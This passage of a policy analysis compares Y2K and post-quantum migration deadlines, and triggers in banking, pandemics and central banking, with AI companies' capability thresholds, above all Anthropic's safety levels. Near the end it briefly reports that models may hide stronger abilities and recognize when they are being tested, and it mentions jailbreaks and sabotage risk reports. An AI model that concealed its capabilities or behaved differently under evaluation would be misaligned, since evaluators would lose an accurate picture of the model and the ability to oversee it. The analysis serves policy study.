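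Thomas's explanation is plausible but hard to test, because hardly any country was still running only unrepaired software by 2000. The tests show that many systems would have failed without repairs, but not that $8.38 billion was the right amount for the US government to spend. Thomas himself says that some suppliers forced customers into pointless upgrades. Many companies also used shortcuts that only put the problem off for 20 years, and a botched fix left the Pentagon unable to process satellite intelligence for two and a half hours at the changeover.

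The dispute matters less for the question of whether dates mobilize people, because the date moved tens of thousands of federal employees and billions of dollars whether the danger was large or small. If skeptics are right, a date can mobilize institutions out of proportion to the danger, which is a reason to be careful about assigning dates to problems.

Loeb draws a different lesson for AI. He thinks people should pay less attention to doomsday and more to dull technical choices that spread through banks, power grids and telephone networks until everyone depends on them. Storing years as two digits was such a choice, and no single computer became dangerous by getting more capable. A capability threshold would miss this kind of danger because it measures what a model can do, not how many organizations rely on it.

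### A danger with no date

Public-key encryption lets two computers that have never shared a secret set up a private connection. Each has a public key that anyone can see and a related private key. RSA, a widely used method, is secure because ordinary computers would take impossibly long to find the two large prime numbers multiplied to make part of the public key. A large enough quantum computer, which uses quantum physics to solve certain problems much faster, could find them. Its owner could then read private messages and forge digital signatures, which prove who sent a message or wrote software.

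Today's quantum computers are far too small for this. GAO's *Quantum Computing* (2026) cites experts who expect a sufficiently powerful one in 10 to 20 years. Estimates vary widely because nobody is sure how large the machine must be or how fast the technology will advance. Waiting to find out is dangerous because spies can copy encrypted data now and decrypt it once they have the machine.

The mathematician Michele Mosca turned this into a simple inequality. Let *x* be the number of years that data must stay secret, *y* the years that migration to new encryption will take, and *z* the years until someone has the machine. If

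*x* + *y* > *z*,

it is already too late to protect everything. The last message encrypted the old way goes out in year *y* and has to stay secret until year *x* + *y*, but anyone who stored a copy can read it from year *z*.

The experts' range for *z* is 10 to 20 years. Counting from the end of 2026, a migration that ends in 2030 takes four years and one that ends in 2035 takes nine. The secrecy periods below are only examples.

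| Data must stay secret for | Migration ends | *x* + *y* | If the machine is 10 years away | If it is 20 years away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 2030 | 9 | In time | In time |
| 5 years | 2035 | 14 | 4 years too late | In time |
| 10 years | 2030 | 14 | 4 years too late | In time |
| 10 years | 2035 | 19 | 9 years too late | In time |
| 25 years | 2030 | 29 | 19 years too late | 9 years too late |
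| 25 years | 2035 | 34 | 24 years too late | 14 years too late |

Finishing the migration five years earlier changes the verdict only if the secrets need to last five years and the quantum computer arrives early. It still helps in the other cases, because each year saved means one less year of traffic that spies can read. But even finishing today would not protect secrets that need to last 25 years if spies have already copied them.

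Signatures allow more time for migration. Nobody can forge one until the machine exists, so *x* is roughly zero and the migration only has to finish before the machine arrives. Comparing the migration time with the time until the machine arrives is like comparing lead time with warning time for a capability threshold.

Officials can also use the inequality to turn a guess about when the machine will arrive into a deadline. An official who assumes that it is 10 years away, and whose secrets must stay safe for five years, has to finish the migration within five years, by the end of 2031. That date is only as reliable as the guess, but the official can budget for it.

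### How governments invented dates

Governments did choose dates, although nobody expects anything in particular to happen on them.

| Rule or plan | Date |
|---|---|
| National Security Memorandum 10 (2022), goal for the whole US government | 2035 |
| Draft from the standards agency, NIST (2024): discourage vulnerable public-key methods, then ban them | After 2030, then after 2035 |
| New purchases for US national security systems must resist quantum attack | January 1, 2027 |
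| Google's own migration | 2029 |
| Executive Order 14412 (June 2026): priority systems must use new methods to set up keys | December 31, 2030 |
| The same order: priority systems must use new methods for signatures | December 31, 2031 |

The Hacker News (2026) describes the June order as moving the government's timeline forward by four to five years. But the order, the White House's *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (2026), applies the new dates only to "high value assets" and "high impact systems", and excludes national security systems, which have separate rules. For other civilian systems, OMB's guidance still runs to 2035, as *The Complete US Post-Quantum Cryptography (PQC) Regulatory Framework in 2026* notes. The same guide had described compliance before June as largely at each agency's discretion.

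The order also depends on Congress for funding, and it gives nobody the right to sue an agency that is late. Contractors may face more pressure, because the order directs officials to propose a purchasing rule that would require contractors to comply by the end of 2030. A company that can't comply could lose government business.

Other countries have been setting dates too. In *PQC Migration Timeline Now Tracks 162 Milestones*, Ivezic (2026) counts 162 milestones across 24 jurisdictions and observes that regulators keep choosing earlier dates. Legislatures and agencies usually postpone deadlines instead.

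At the start of December 2026, the danger itself seemed closer. The White House's cyber office (ONCD), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA announced in their *Joint Statement from ONCD, NSA, and CISA on Recent Advances* that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some encryption now in use. They saw no "immediate and widespread threat" and did not name the affected methods. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, point out that the NSA did not say in its accompanying guidance that any algorithm had been broken.

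*Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) collects what outsiders have heard or guessed. The security expert Bruce Schneier wrote that a reliable source had told him P-256, a method used across much of the internet, was "broken". Cryptographers use that word, however, for attacks that may be far from practical. Another specialist, Filippo Valsorda, inferred that the attack might not need a quantum computer. If he is right, years of estimates of *z* were based on the wrong kind of machine. No one had confirmed either claim by December 4.

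Officials again responded to evidence of a new capability by setting dates. On December 3, NIST promised an earlier timetable for retiring the old methods.

Soghoian worries that the result will be a hurried version of the year 2000 repair, without the years of planning and testing, and that important systems will go down during the changeover.

### Whether the invented dates moved any work

The dates have changed plans and purchases. The June order gave each agency 30 days to name someone to lead its migration and requires NIST to complete a trial on some of its own systems by the end of 2027. Coker (2026), in *NIST Publishes Guidance to Meet Federal Post-Quantum Deadlines*, reported that NIST published guidance in October to help agencies meet the new deadlines. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, notes that the NSA's December advisory came 30 days before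 the new purchasing rule for national security systems, so the warning had an immediate use.

There is much less evidence of finished work. GAO examined whether 24 large agencies had taken basic preparatory steps, such as listing their vulnerable encryption, estimating the cost of replacing it and planning tests. None had fully done so, and GAO made 89 recommendations to 23 of them. GAO published these findings in October 2026, but they come from a restricted report of September 2025. They therefore describe agencies working toward 2035 and can't show whether the June order has helped.

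Products are further along than agencies, at least in part. An October review by MITRE, a nonprofit that runs research centers for the government, found that suppliers were already shipping new methods for exchanging keys, while those for signatures lagged (summarized in Ivezic 2026, *MITRE PQC Capability Development Report*).

Agencies were much further along with the year 2000 repair by mid-1997, when they had assessed all but 3 percent of their systems for the date fault. But they then had only two and a half years left, whereas in September 2025 they had more than ten years until 2035. The equivalent point before 2000 was in 1989, when hardly anyone in government was working on two-digit years. By that measure, the quantum migration started early. Mosca's inequality is a harsher measure, because migrating later does not protect data that spies copied during a slow start.

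So far, deadlines set by policy appear to have got institutions to prepare, but it is too early to know whether they will get them to finish. An agency that ignored OMB's March 1999 deadline still faced the date change itself in January 2000. No system will stop working on January 1, 2031, because its owner missed the 2030 deadline, so an agency that ignores it will answer only to its superiors, unless an attack comes first.

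### Other reasons these repairs could work

In both cases, people knew how to fix the problem. Programmers in 1997 could already store a four-digit year, but agencies preparing for quantum computers had no finished standard to adopt until NIST published its first quantum-resistant standards in August 2024, regardless of their deadline. This explains some of their slow progress.

The new encryption is a less certain fix than adding two digits to the year. In November 2026, Anthropic published a quantum method, found with unreleased Claude models, that in theory weakens the mathematics behind two of the new standards. The attack is nowhere near practical. Otto (2026), in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention*, reports that outside cryptographers estimate it would need a number of operations at least 302 digits long. NIST has also picked a backup that uses different mathematics.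 Still, organizations may have to change their encryption again, and security experts now urge them to build systems that make this easy. Such systems would shorten *y* for the next migration, which helps no matter how wrong the forecasts of *z* are.

AI developers know how to restrict access to a model or guard its weights, but nobody has a dependable way to make a highly capable model safe. A deadline can bring money and researchers to that problem, but they would still have to find a fix before anyone could install it.

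Owners also had selfish reasons to repair their systems. By 1997, most audit firms had warned clients that they would not approve accounts without proof of readiness. Visa prepared to fine banks up to £10,000 a month for systems that weren't ready. *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that in December 2026 eight technology companies, including Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft, endorsed a faster move to new encryption. Their customers would suffer if encryption failed, and several of the companies sell cloud services that make migration easier. By contrast, an AI company that delays a model mainly protects people who will never pay it for the delay.

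No company gained an advantage over its rivals by finishing the year 2000 repair last. Companies that started late saved money because the tools got cheaper, but a bank would not have won customers by letting its computers fail. An AI laboratory, however, could win many customers by being the last to slow down.

Anyone could also test for the year 2000 problem by setting a clock forward and watching a system fail, which made the danger hard to dismiss and the repair easy to check. Neither quantum computing nor AI has this advantage. The owner of the first powerful quantum computer might keep it secret, as an AI company might with a worrying test result. The quantum migration is therefore the better guide to AI, and its firmest deadlines are still four and five years away.

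## What happened when triggers were reached in banking, pandemics and central banking

In banking, public health and central banking, officials have written triggers in advance that were later reached, so these cases show whether institutions do what they said they would. Nobody knows yet how officials would respond to the quantum computer they are preparing for, because it hasn't been built. The banking, health and central banking cases may make triggers look worse than they are, because the most thorough reviews follow disasters and few people investigate a trigger that worked.

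### Bank capital

A bank's capital is roughly what its owners would have left if the bank sold everything it owned and paid everything it owed. It absorbs losses before they reach depositors. If a US bank's capital runs out, a Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) fund repays insured depositors.

Until 1991, supervisors had wide discretion over how to handle a bank that was short of capital. They usually worked with the bank informally, according to GAO's *Bank Supervision* (1991), and in about half of 72 sampled cases they neither raised its capital nor corrected the cause of the shortage. Later that year, Congress passed a law that took away much of this discretion. It sorts banks into five categories and requires supervisors to act more forcefully each time a bank drops to a lower category.

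| Category | Capital as a share of assets | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Well capitalized | 5% or more | Nothing |
| Adequately capitalized | 4% or more | Supervisors can restrict some risky deposits |
| Undercapitalized | Less than 4% | The bank must carry out a plan to restore its capital |
| Significantly undercapitalized | Less than 3% | Stricter measures, which can include dismissing managers |
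| Critically undercapitalized | 2% or less | Supervisors must generally close the bank within 90 days |

Two other ratios, which give more weight to riskier assets, can also put a bank in a lower category. Banks report the figures every quarter, so working out the category takes little judgment. Each bank has a particular supervisor who must respond.

The law's first serious test came with the financial crisis that began in 2007, after bank failures had fallen from 180 in 1992 to 4 in 2004. GAO's *Bank Regulation* (2011) tracked the 569 banks that fell into the bottom three categories between January 2006 and September 2010. By the end of that period, 270 had failed, 223 were still in trouble, 46 had dissolved at little or no cost to the fund, and only 30 were open and out of trouble. Another 25 banks failed without entering the bottom three categories.

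All 270 failures cost the fund money, and the median loss was 27.7 percent of the bank's assets. In theory, the fund loses nothing if supervisors close a bank while its capital still equals 2 percent of its assets. Some of the loss arises because closing a bank is expensive and buyers pay little for a failed bank's loans. But a loss this large suggests that the reported capital was badly out of date.

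Capital lags because a loan goes bad before the bank records the loss. At the end of 2007, overdue loans and similar problem assets made up 3.2 percent of assets at banks that later failed, compared with 1.0 percent at healthy banks. Once recorded, even small losses can use up capital quickly. A hypothetical bank with $100 million in assets and $6 million in capital is well capitalized, but writing off $4.1 million in loans would put it in the lowest category. Of the 270 banks that entered the process and failed, 108 skipped the undercapitalized category and entered at one of the two lower ones.

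Supervisors usually identified troubled banks well before they failed. They had put 82.5 percent of 252 failed banks on a watch list in the two years before failure, and the median time between listing and failure was 631 days. Yet of 60 banks that failed between January 2008 and June 2009, half received no enforcement action until their last 180 days. One bank in GAO's case studies went on a watch list at the end of 2007, received its first enforcement action 18 months later and became undercapitalized three months after that. Supervisors acted earlier as the crisis went on, and the share of banks with no action until the last 180 days fell to about 22 percent among later failures.

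Supervisors could therefore choose whether to act on early warnings and were required to act only later, when it was often too late. The 1991 law also let them demand a plan from a bank with bad loans or poor management, whatever its capital, but didn't require them to. GAO had found that they made little use of this power.

GAO recommended that regulators consider additional triggers that would require earlier action. Most of the 29 experts it surveyed wanted changes to the system, and 18 thought that another trigger, such as the quality of a bank's loans, would make it more effective. The drawback is false alarms. In GAO's model, increasing a bank's problem loans by one standard deviation, a fairly large amount, raised its chance of failing within a year from 2.8 to 7.8 percent. About 92 of every 100 such banks would survive the year anyway, and forcing all of them to cut back would be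 expensive.

The evidence that the rule helped is weak. After allowing for the banks' financial condition, GAO found that the fund lost 1 to 3 percentage points less on failed banks that had gone through the process than on those that hadn't. The difference was not statistically significant, but with only 25 banks in the comparison group, the test could easily have missed a benefit of that size.

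That comparison also leaves out banks that never failed, which may be where the rule helped most. FDIC officials told GAO that banks often hold extra capital to stay clear of the thresholds. If so, the thresholds got banks to prepare without a deadline, because each bank knew where the thresholds were and what would happen if it crossed them. But banks may have had other reasons to hold extra capital, and the officials were describing a system they helped run.

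Supervisors also said the rule made it easier to close banks. State officials often came under heavy pressure to give a failing bank more time, and the law gave them the authority to refuse and a procedure to follow. The 90-day limit gave the FDIC and possible buyers time to inspect the bank's loans, which FDIC officials said led to higher bids. These benefits are plausible, and they don't depend on the trigger being early.

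### Two alarms for one virus

In 2020, the highest alert the World Health Organization (WHO) could declare was a "public health emergency of international concern." Under the International Health Regulations, which bind its member states, an event can qualify if it meets at least two of four conditions: it seriously affects public health, it is unusual or unexpected, it carries a significant risk of spreading across borders, or it carries a significant risk of travel or trade restrictions. WHO's Director-General makes the final decision after taking advice from a committee of experts and hearing from the affected country.

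Each of those conditions requires judgment. When the committee met on January 22 and 23, 2020, to discuss the new coronavirus in Wuhan, its members were split. The Director-General declared an emergency on January 30, when there were 98 known cases in 18 countries outside China. *COVID-19* (2021), an outside review by the Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, concluded that the outbreak had probably met the criteria by January 22, so ambiguity had delayed the declaration by about eight days.

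Governments then lost far more time. WHO's committee said that countries could still interrupt the spread of the virus if they found cases early, isolated and treated patients, traced contacts and kept people apart. Only a minority of countries set up a comprehensive response, and the Panel called February 2020 "a lost month." It said that most governments didn't grasp the threat or know how to respond, and that waiting seemed less burdensome than acting while the consequences were uncertain. Helen Clark, who co-chaired the Panel, doubted that an earlier declaration would have changed much. Because governments did so little, "we might still have ended up in the same place," she said in *World could have prevented COVID-19 catastrophe*.

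On March 11, alarmed by the inaction, WHO called the outbreak a pandemic. By then it knew of 118,000 cases in 114 countries. The regulations neither used nor defined the word "pandemic," so using it created no new powers or duties. But everyone knew roughly what the word meant, while many people apparently hadn't understood that the January declaration was WHO's highest alert. The Panel found that in a strikingly large number of countries, governments took concerted action only after the March announcement.

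Grépin, Song and colleagues (2024), in *The adoption of international travel measures*, found that more than 60 percent of WHO's 194 member states had adopted some travel measure before the declaration on January 30, typically health checks on travelers and some form of travel restriction. More countries added restrictions and quarantines in the weeks after the declaration, even though WHO had recommended no travel restrictions. The number of countries adopting measures fell in late February, then peaked at 177 in the third week of March. Only six countries had fully closed a border before WHO used the word "pandemic," but nearly 35 percent of all member states did so within the following month.

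Governments did act in January, but they took measures that were quick to introduce. A government can stop flights with a single order, while testing, contact tracing and isolation require laboratories and trained staff. Reviews have generally found that health checks on travelers did little to identify infected people. The first alarm may have led governments to take easy measures at the border without preparing at home.

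It is hard to tell how much the word "pandemic" mattered, because cases were multiplying and hospitals in some countries were filling up at the same time. Grépin and colleagues don't claim that the announcement caused the surge in March, but they cite Worsnop and colleagues (2022), who found that the timing of travel measures was linked to the announcement after allowing for media attention and the number of reported cases. The word probably had some effect of its own, but governments may also have acted because the danger had become visible.

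WHO could recommend measures after its January declaration, but governments could ignore the recommendations, and many did. In the Panel's view, the regulations put more emphasis on what countries should not do than on what they should. In 2024 member states agreed to add a second kind of declaration, a "pandemic emergency." This lets WHO formally use the word "pandemic," which seemed to prompt governments to act in March 2020, although a clearer warning may not help a government that still doesn't know how to respond.

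Some governments did know. Several Asian countries had set up clear chains of command after the 2003 outbreak of SARS, a related virus, and countries that had fought Ebola quickly reused what they had learned. The Independent Panel's *How an outbreak became a pandemic* (2021) found that countries' scores on formal assessments of readiness bore no relation to how well they contained the virus. The United States ranked highest on one of the indexes. Practice at responding seems to have helped more than scoring well for having plans, much as rehearsal strengthened the if-then plans in psychologists' experiments.

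### Pandemic insurance

During the 2014 Ebola outbreak, donors took too long to send money to West Africa. The World Bank responded by arranging insurance for the world's poorest countries that would pay out under set conditions. In 2017 it sold pandemic bonds to investors and made similar contracts with insurers, for up to $425 million in total. Investors who buy pandemic bonds lend money and collect interest. If an outbreak meets the conditions, they lose some or all of the loan, and the money pays for the response.

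The first big test came with the Ebola outbreak that began in the Democratic Republic of the Congo in August 2018. The insurance would pay $45 million once officials confirmed 250 deaths, including at least 20 in a second country. By late July 2019, about 1,700 people had died in the Congo but only a few in neighboring Uganda, so the insurance paid nothing (Tacheva, Brown and colleagues, *The devil's in the detail*, 2025). Michael Bennett, a World Bank official, told Reuters (Strohecker) that the bonds were meant for outbreaks that crossed borders and required a set number of cases or deaths "in more than one country".

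The contract had worked as written, but it required 20 deaths in a second country. By then the first country had already failed to contain the disease, and money helps most while the disease can still be contained. The same World Bank facility also had a smaller cash fund, whose steering body could approve a payment without waiting for deaths abroad. The fund gave $50 million to fight the outbreak. Here discretion was faster than a fixed trigger, the reverse of what happened in banking. One likely reason is that the steering body's job was to hand out money, while a bank supervisor who acts early has to impose costs on a bank that may resist.

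COVID-19 did trigger the insurance. According to the World Bank's *Fact Sheet* (2020), the outbreak had to have lasted at least 12 weeks and killed at least 250 people in the countries that the World Bank serves. More than one country had to have at least 20 deaths, and cases had to be growing exponentially. AIR Worldwide, an outside company, checked whether these conditions were met.

| Date | What happened |
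|---|---|
| December 31, 2019 | The outbreak begins, for the purposes of the contract |
| January 30, 2020 | WHO declares an international emergency |
| March 24 | The 12-week wait ends |
| March 31 | The first week that meets the growth condition begins |
| April 16–17 | AIR Worldwide reports that the outbreak has met every condition |
| April 27 | The steering body allocates $195.84 million to 64 countries |
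| September 30 | All the money has reached its recipients |

The growth condition alone added more than two weeks, because AIR Worldwide needed data from the following week before it could judge the first week. Response costs can rise quickly in that time. Tacheva and colleagues cite estimates that an effective response to Ebola in 2014 would have cost $5 million in the first month, $71 million three months later, and $490 million one month after that.

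The World Bank points out that when the outbreak met the conditions, the poorest countries had only 4,653 reported cases, or 0.62 percent of the world's total. The money was early by that measure, but countries with few tests report few cases. The rules also barred spending the money on preparation, and a country the virus had not yet reached could not receive any of it.

The insurance paid out $195.84 million, which was the most the contracts allowed for a coronavirus and more than the $107.2 million donors had paid in premiums. Investors who stood to lose money had no say in whether the outbreak qualified. An early trigger would have been harder to write, because investors want conditions that nobody can dispute, and almost every number is disputable in the first weeks of an outbreak. Critics whom Tacheva and colleagues quote argue that investors would not have bought the bonds unless a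 payout was unlikely. The World Bank let the insurance lapse in July 2020.

### Interest rates tied to unemployment

Central banks have used thresholds to reassure people that policy will not change for a while. In August 2013, the Bank of England's main interest rate, Bank Rate, was 0.5 percent, and Britain was beginning to recover from a long slump. The Bank worried that the recovery would stall if markets and borrowers expected rates to rise too soon. On August 7 it announced that it would not consider raising Bank Rate until unemployment had fallen to 7 percent.

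The promise would lapse under any of three "knockout" conditions, according to *Forward guidance by the Monetary Policy Committee* (2013) from the OBR, the government's independent budget forecaster. These covered forecasts of inflation, the public's expectations of inflation, and financial stability. Even if the promise lapsed, there was "no presumption" that the Bank of England would raise rates immediately, according to its *BoE provides explicit guidance regarding the future conduct of monetary policy* (2013).

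The Bank's governor, Mark Carney, stressed that the promise depended on the state of the economy and had no date, as Business Insider's *LIVE* reported. The US Federal Reserve had made the same change in December 2012, when it stopped telling markets that rates would probably stay low at least until mid-2015 and instead set an unemployment threshold of 6.5 percent, provided that inflation stayed under control. Central bankers had reason to prefer a threshold, because a promise tied to unemployment adjusts by itself if the economy recovers faster or slower than expected, when a fixed date would turn out wrong.

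These promises worked by steering expectations. Economics Online's *Forward guidance* quotes the Bank of England as wanting to reduce the risk that "market interest rates rise prematurely." To keep its promise, the Bank only had to leave the interest rate unchanged. It didn't have to hire staff, build anything or finish a job in time, so the episode can't show that a threshold mobilizes an institution, though it does show how well experts can predict when a threshold will be reached and what an institution does when that happens early.

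Predictions of when unemployment would reach 7 percent were poor. The Bank of England's promise was supposed to last about three years, according to the commentary *Forward guidance isn't what it used to be* (2014), and the Bank replaced it after six months. Outside forecasters did little better. The Bank's *Minutes January 2014* (2014) reported that economists surveyed by Reuters had just brought forward the date they expected unemployment to reach 7 percent, to February 2015. A month later, the Bank's *Inflation Report* (2014) put unemployment at 7.1 percent in the three months to November and said that it would probably reach 7 percent by spring. City A.M.'s *Bank of England sees unemployment falling below threshold* reported that the Bank expected 6.9 percent for January alone.

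The threshold was therefore being reached more than two years before the promise was meant to end, and about a year before the date forecasters had given in January. The forecasters were professionals predicting an official statistic with a long history, and anyone predicting when an AI model will reach a capability threshold has much less evidence to use.

Unemployment fell quickly because employers took on almost half a million more people in about six months, while output per worker barely improved. The Bank had chosen unemployment because the figure is fairly stable, statisticians seldom revise it much, and the public understands it. It knew that unemployment captured only part of the economy's spare capacity, meaning how much the economy could grow before prices began to rise too fast. In February 2014, it judged that spare capacity was still worth 1 to 1.5 percent of annual output,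 partly because many people with jobs wanted to work longer hours. Bank staff had also lowered their estimate of the sustainable unemployment rate to between 6 and 6.5 percent.

The Bank replaced its conditional promise with new guidance. It would try to use up spare capacity over two to three years, and any rise in Bank Rate would be gradual, to a level well below the 5 percent that was normal before the financial crisis. Unlike the unemployment rate, which anyone could look up, spare capacity is the Bank's own estimate. The economist George Buckley saw the new guidance as a return to traditional policymaking (Buckley, *Carney's forward guidance replaced by traditional policymaking*).

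The Bank had not broken its word, because it had said from the start that 7 percent was only the point at which it would reconsider its policy. The economists in the Reuters survey seem to have understood this, since they brought forward their forecast for 7 percent unemployment but not their forecast for the first rate rise. Financial markets reacted more, and by January investors expected the first rise a few months sooner than they had in December.

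The change of policy was also defensible, since inflation had fallen to its 2 percent target and there was no urgent need to raise rates. Still, the Bank replaced its threshold with a number that outsiders couldn't check, just as the threshold was being reached. A central bank publishes its forecasts and the minutes of its meetings, which help outsiders judge its decisions. They would have less to judge an AI company by if it made the same kind of change to a test that its new model was about to pass.

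### How the triggers failed

Most of these kinds of failure also threaten capability thresholds, because triggers can lag, be ambiguous or move. The watch lists and the WHO declaration had a further weakness. They didn't require anyone to act, and a trigger like that leaves everyone free to wait even when it is reached early and publicly.

| Trigger | What officials measure | Who decides | What must follow | Main failure |
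|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank capital | Quarterly accounts | The bank's supervisor | Restrictions, then closure | Lagging |
| Supervisors' watch lists | Financial models and inspections | The bank's supervisor | Nothing in particular | No duty |
| WHO emergency | Four conditions that need judgment | The Director-General | Advice that governments may ignore | Ambiguous for a week, then no duty |
| Pandemic insurance | Reported cases and deaths | An outside company | Payment | Lagging |
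| Bank of England threshold | Official unemployment rate | The Bank's rate-setting committee | A reassessment | Moving |

Correcting one of these failures can cause another. The World Bank made its conditions precise enough to enforce, which meant waiting for confirmed deaths. WHO's criteria allowed it to act while there were still few cases, but experts could disagree about whether an outbreak met them. Early evidence is usually ambiguous, and by the time it is clear, some of the time for useful action has passed.

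This also helps explain why the strictest duties tend to be tied to the triggers that are reached last. Congress could order supervisors to close a bank when its capital fell to 2 percent because everyone could agree on the number. Ordering them to close every bank that worried an inspector would have been much harder, and most of those closures would have been mistakes.

The bank rule and the pandemic insurance came closest to working as written, and they share three features. Officials collected the figures routinely, whether or not anyone suspected trouble. A named supervisor or company had to say whether the figures met the conditions. A statute or contract then required a response, which made it harder to argue for more time. WHO had a named decision-maker, but governments had no duty to respond. The Bank of England had a routine measurement and a named decision-maker, and it managed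 without a legal duty because its promise was so easy to keep. An AI evaluation that experts interpret differently would fall short as a measurement, no matter who was named to decide.

All three features make a response more dependable, but not earlier. To get an earlier response, officials would also have to attach duties to early warnings, and the duties would have to be modest enough to carry out when the warning may well be false. For example, a law could require a supervisor to inspect a bank within a month of its joining a watch list and either take action or explain in writing why none was needed, whereas closing the bank because it was listed would be reckless. The median time between listing and failure was 631 days, so even a slow supervisor would have had time to do more.

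## The record of capability thresholds at AI companies

AI companies have used capability thresholds for about three years, while US bank supervisors have used capital triggers for more than 30. Most of the detailed evidence on capability thresholds comes from Anthropic, which published the first safety policy of this kind in September 2023. One of its thresholds prompted work across the company before any model had clearly reached it. Reaching it did little to get governments to act, and Anthropic has since redefined or dropped several higher thresholds.

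### Anthropic's safety levels

Anthropic sorts its protections into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. Each level has a deployment standard, which covers how people use a model, and a security standard, which covers theft of the model's weights. Until May 2025, the second level (ASL-2) was enough for every model the company released. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) tied four capability thresholds to the levels above ASL-2.

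| Threshold | What the model could do | What Anthropic needed in place |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons, lower | Significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | ASL-3 deployment and security standards |
| Weapons, higher | Substantially help the weapons programs of moderately resourced states | ASL-4 standards, still to be written |
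| AI research, lower | Fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic who works remotely | ASL-3 security, plus a written case that the risks from models with bad goals were acceptable |
| AI research, higher | Dramatically speed up AI progress | At least ASL-4 security, able to stop theft by states |

The policy required Anthropic to show that a new model was well below a threshold. If the company couldn't, it had to act as though the model had crossed that threshold.

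When it released version 3.0 of the policy, Anthropic (2026) said it had originally hoped the thresholds would make its own staff treat safeguards as a requirement for launching models, and that other companies would copy the policy. It had also hoped to use the evidence that a model had crossed an important threshold to persuade governments and rivals to act too. By the time the highest levels applied, it hoped, governments would help with protections that no company could build alone.

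### What the approaching threshold got done

The first hope largely came true. The October 2024 entry in Anthropic's public log of changes to the policy describes the ASL-3 protections its teams were already building (Anthropic, 2026). These included classifiers, AI programs that check users' requests and the model's answers and block dangerous ones. Other programs would look for misuse afterwards, and staff would respond quickly to new jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its restrictions).

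Anthropic started work on these protections when no model yet needed them because it expected its next models to carry an increasing risk of meeting the threshold, according to its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025). On May 22, 2025, seven months after publishing the plan, it released Claude Opus 4 under the ASL-3 standards. According to the same document, the company had not yet determined whether the model required them.

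Karnofsky joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 and later led the rewrite of its policy. In February 2026, he described in detail how the old policy had affected the company. He believes that Anthropic's models resist jailbreaks on weapons topics better than they would have without a similar policy, and that researchers prioritized classifiers largely because of the policy.

Coordinating the rest of the company was at least as important. Engineers had to build the classifiers into Anthropic's products without making them too slow or expensive. Other staff had to deal with customers whose harmless requests the classifiers blocked, decide whom to exempt, and make sure partners selling access to the models ran the same checks. These people had different managers and priorities, and some disagreed about what was dangerous. A public goal gave them a reason to cooperate, and a Responsible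 Scaling Officer met regularly with the departments involved. This is mobilization as defined earlier, and Anthropic finished the work in time for the first model that might need it.

The policy also made backsliding more awkward. Anthropic wrote a report to convince its board and the public that it met the ASL-3 standard. Since then, when staff have considered changing a safeguard, someone has often pointed out that they would have to explain the change in the next report.

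Karnofsky is less sure about security. The threshold led Anthropic to build up its security staff and tools, and to limit how fast data could leave its network, which makes a large set of model weights harder to steal. He considers those limits a reasonable bet, but he worries that concentrating on the weights led Anthropic to neglect many small, dull improvements that would have protected it against a wider range of attacks. He is even unsure whether resistance to jailbreaks on a few topics deserved the effort it got. Federal agencies similarly moved staff to rules with deadlines, whether or not those rules were the best use of their time.

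Nearly all of this comes from Karnofsky, who was defending a rewrite he had led and is married to Anthropic's president. We can't know what the company would have built without the policy, and it had other reasons to avoid a scandal over weapons. Dated documents do confirm that Anthropic published its plan months before it released a model that might need the protections. Karnofsky also describes failures that companies normally keep private, which makes the rest of his account easier to believe. No insider at OpenAI or Google DeepMind has given a comparably candid account, so it is hard to know whether their thresholds worked the same way.

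### A threshold that nobody could confirm

In February 2026, Anthropic said its capability levels had proved "far more ambiguous than we anticipated." Its models now pass most of the biology tests it can run quickly, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low. But passing such simple tests doesn't show that the risk is high either.

The natural next step was an experiment with people in a laboratory. Anthropic supported an extensive trial of this kind but reported that the results remained ambiguous, especially because such studies take so long that more powerful models are available before they end. Nine months after Anthropic activated ASL-3, Karnofsky wrote that the company still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high.

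This ambiguity caused little trouble inside Anthropic, because its policy called for the protections if the company couldn't rule out that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold. The protections were also nearly ready and, in the company's judgment, reasonably cheap. The same doubt weakened Anthropic's case outside the company, because a government deciding whether to restrict a whole industry wants better evidence than a developer's statement that it isn't sure.

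The AI-research thresholds raised the same problem. In February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the lower one. The company said that ruling out that a model had crossed it was becoming harder and required more subjective assessments than it would have liked. It had therefore promised to publish a sabotage risk report for each new model that was clearly more capable than Opus 4.5.

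Tests may become harder to trust as models improve. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, acknowledges that models may have stronger hidden abilities than the company believes and may recognize more often when they are being tested. Bank regulators may rely on an outdated capital ratio, but they don't face the problem of a test subject that can recognize the test.

### The pressure not to cross

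The third level worked partly because Anthropic could reach it. Karnofsky describes a very different mood when the company tried to prepare for the fourth and fifth. The policy implied that Anthropic would have to protect its model weights from state-backed attackers, and its leaders thought there was a reasonable chance models would need this protection within two years. He saw no plausible way to provide it in that time without pausing development, possibly for years, or restricting models so heavily that the effect would be similar. The research organization RAND had concluded that security against the most capable states was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies.

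The urgency disappeared. Staff could try long shots that would probably waste money, or they could improve security gradually and hope that the requirement didn't apply soon. Karnofsky concludes that a goal mobilizes people best when it is ambitious but achievable. He compares this to running five kilometers, which he does faster when he tries to beat his own record than when he tries to set a world record.

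The Environmental Protection Agency also received deadlines it couldn't meet, but it couldn't deny that the date had arrived. A company that can't meet a threshold's requirements can instead decide that its model hasn't reached the threshold. Karnofsky felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models lacked the relevant abilities or that the safeguards were on track. Finding that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds could have been extremely damaging to Anthropic, and he expected it to bring little public benefit.

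He doesn't think the company gave in to the pressure and made unreasonable judgments. Outsiders have no good way to check, because ambiguous results can support an honest judgment that a threshold hasn't been reached as easily as a convenient one. Still, his account is strong evidence that the incentive exists, because he is a senior insider who took part in the decisions.

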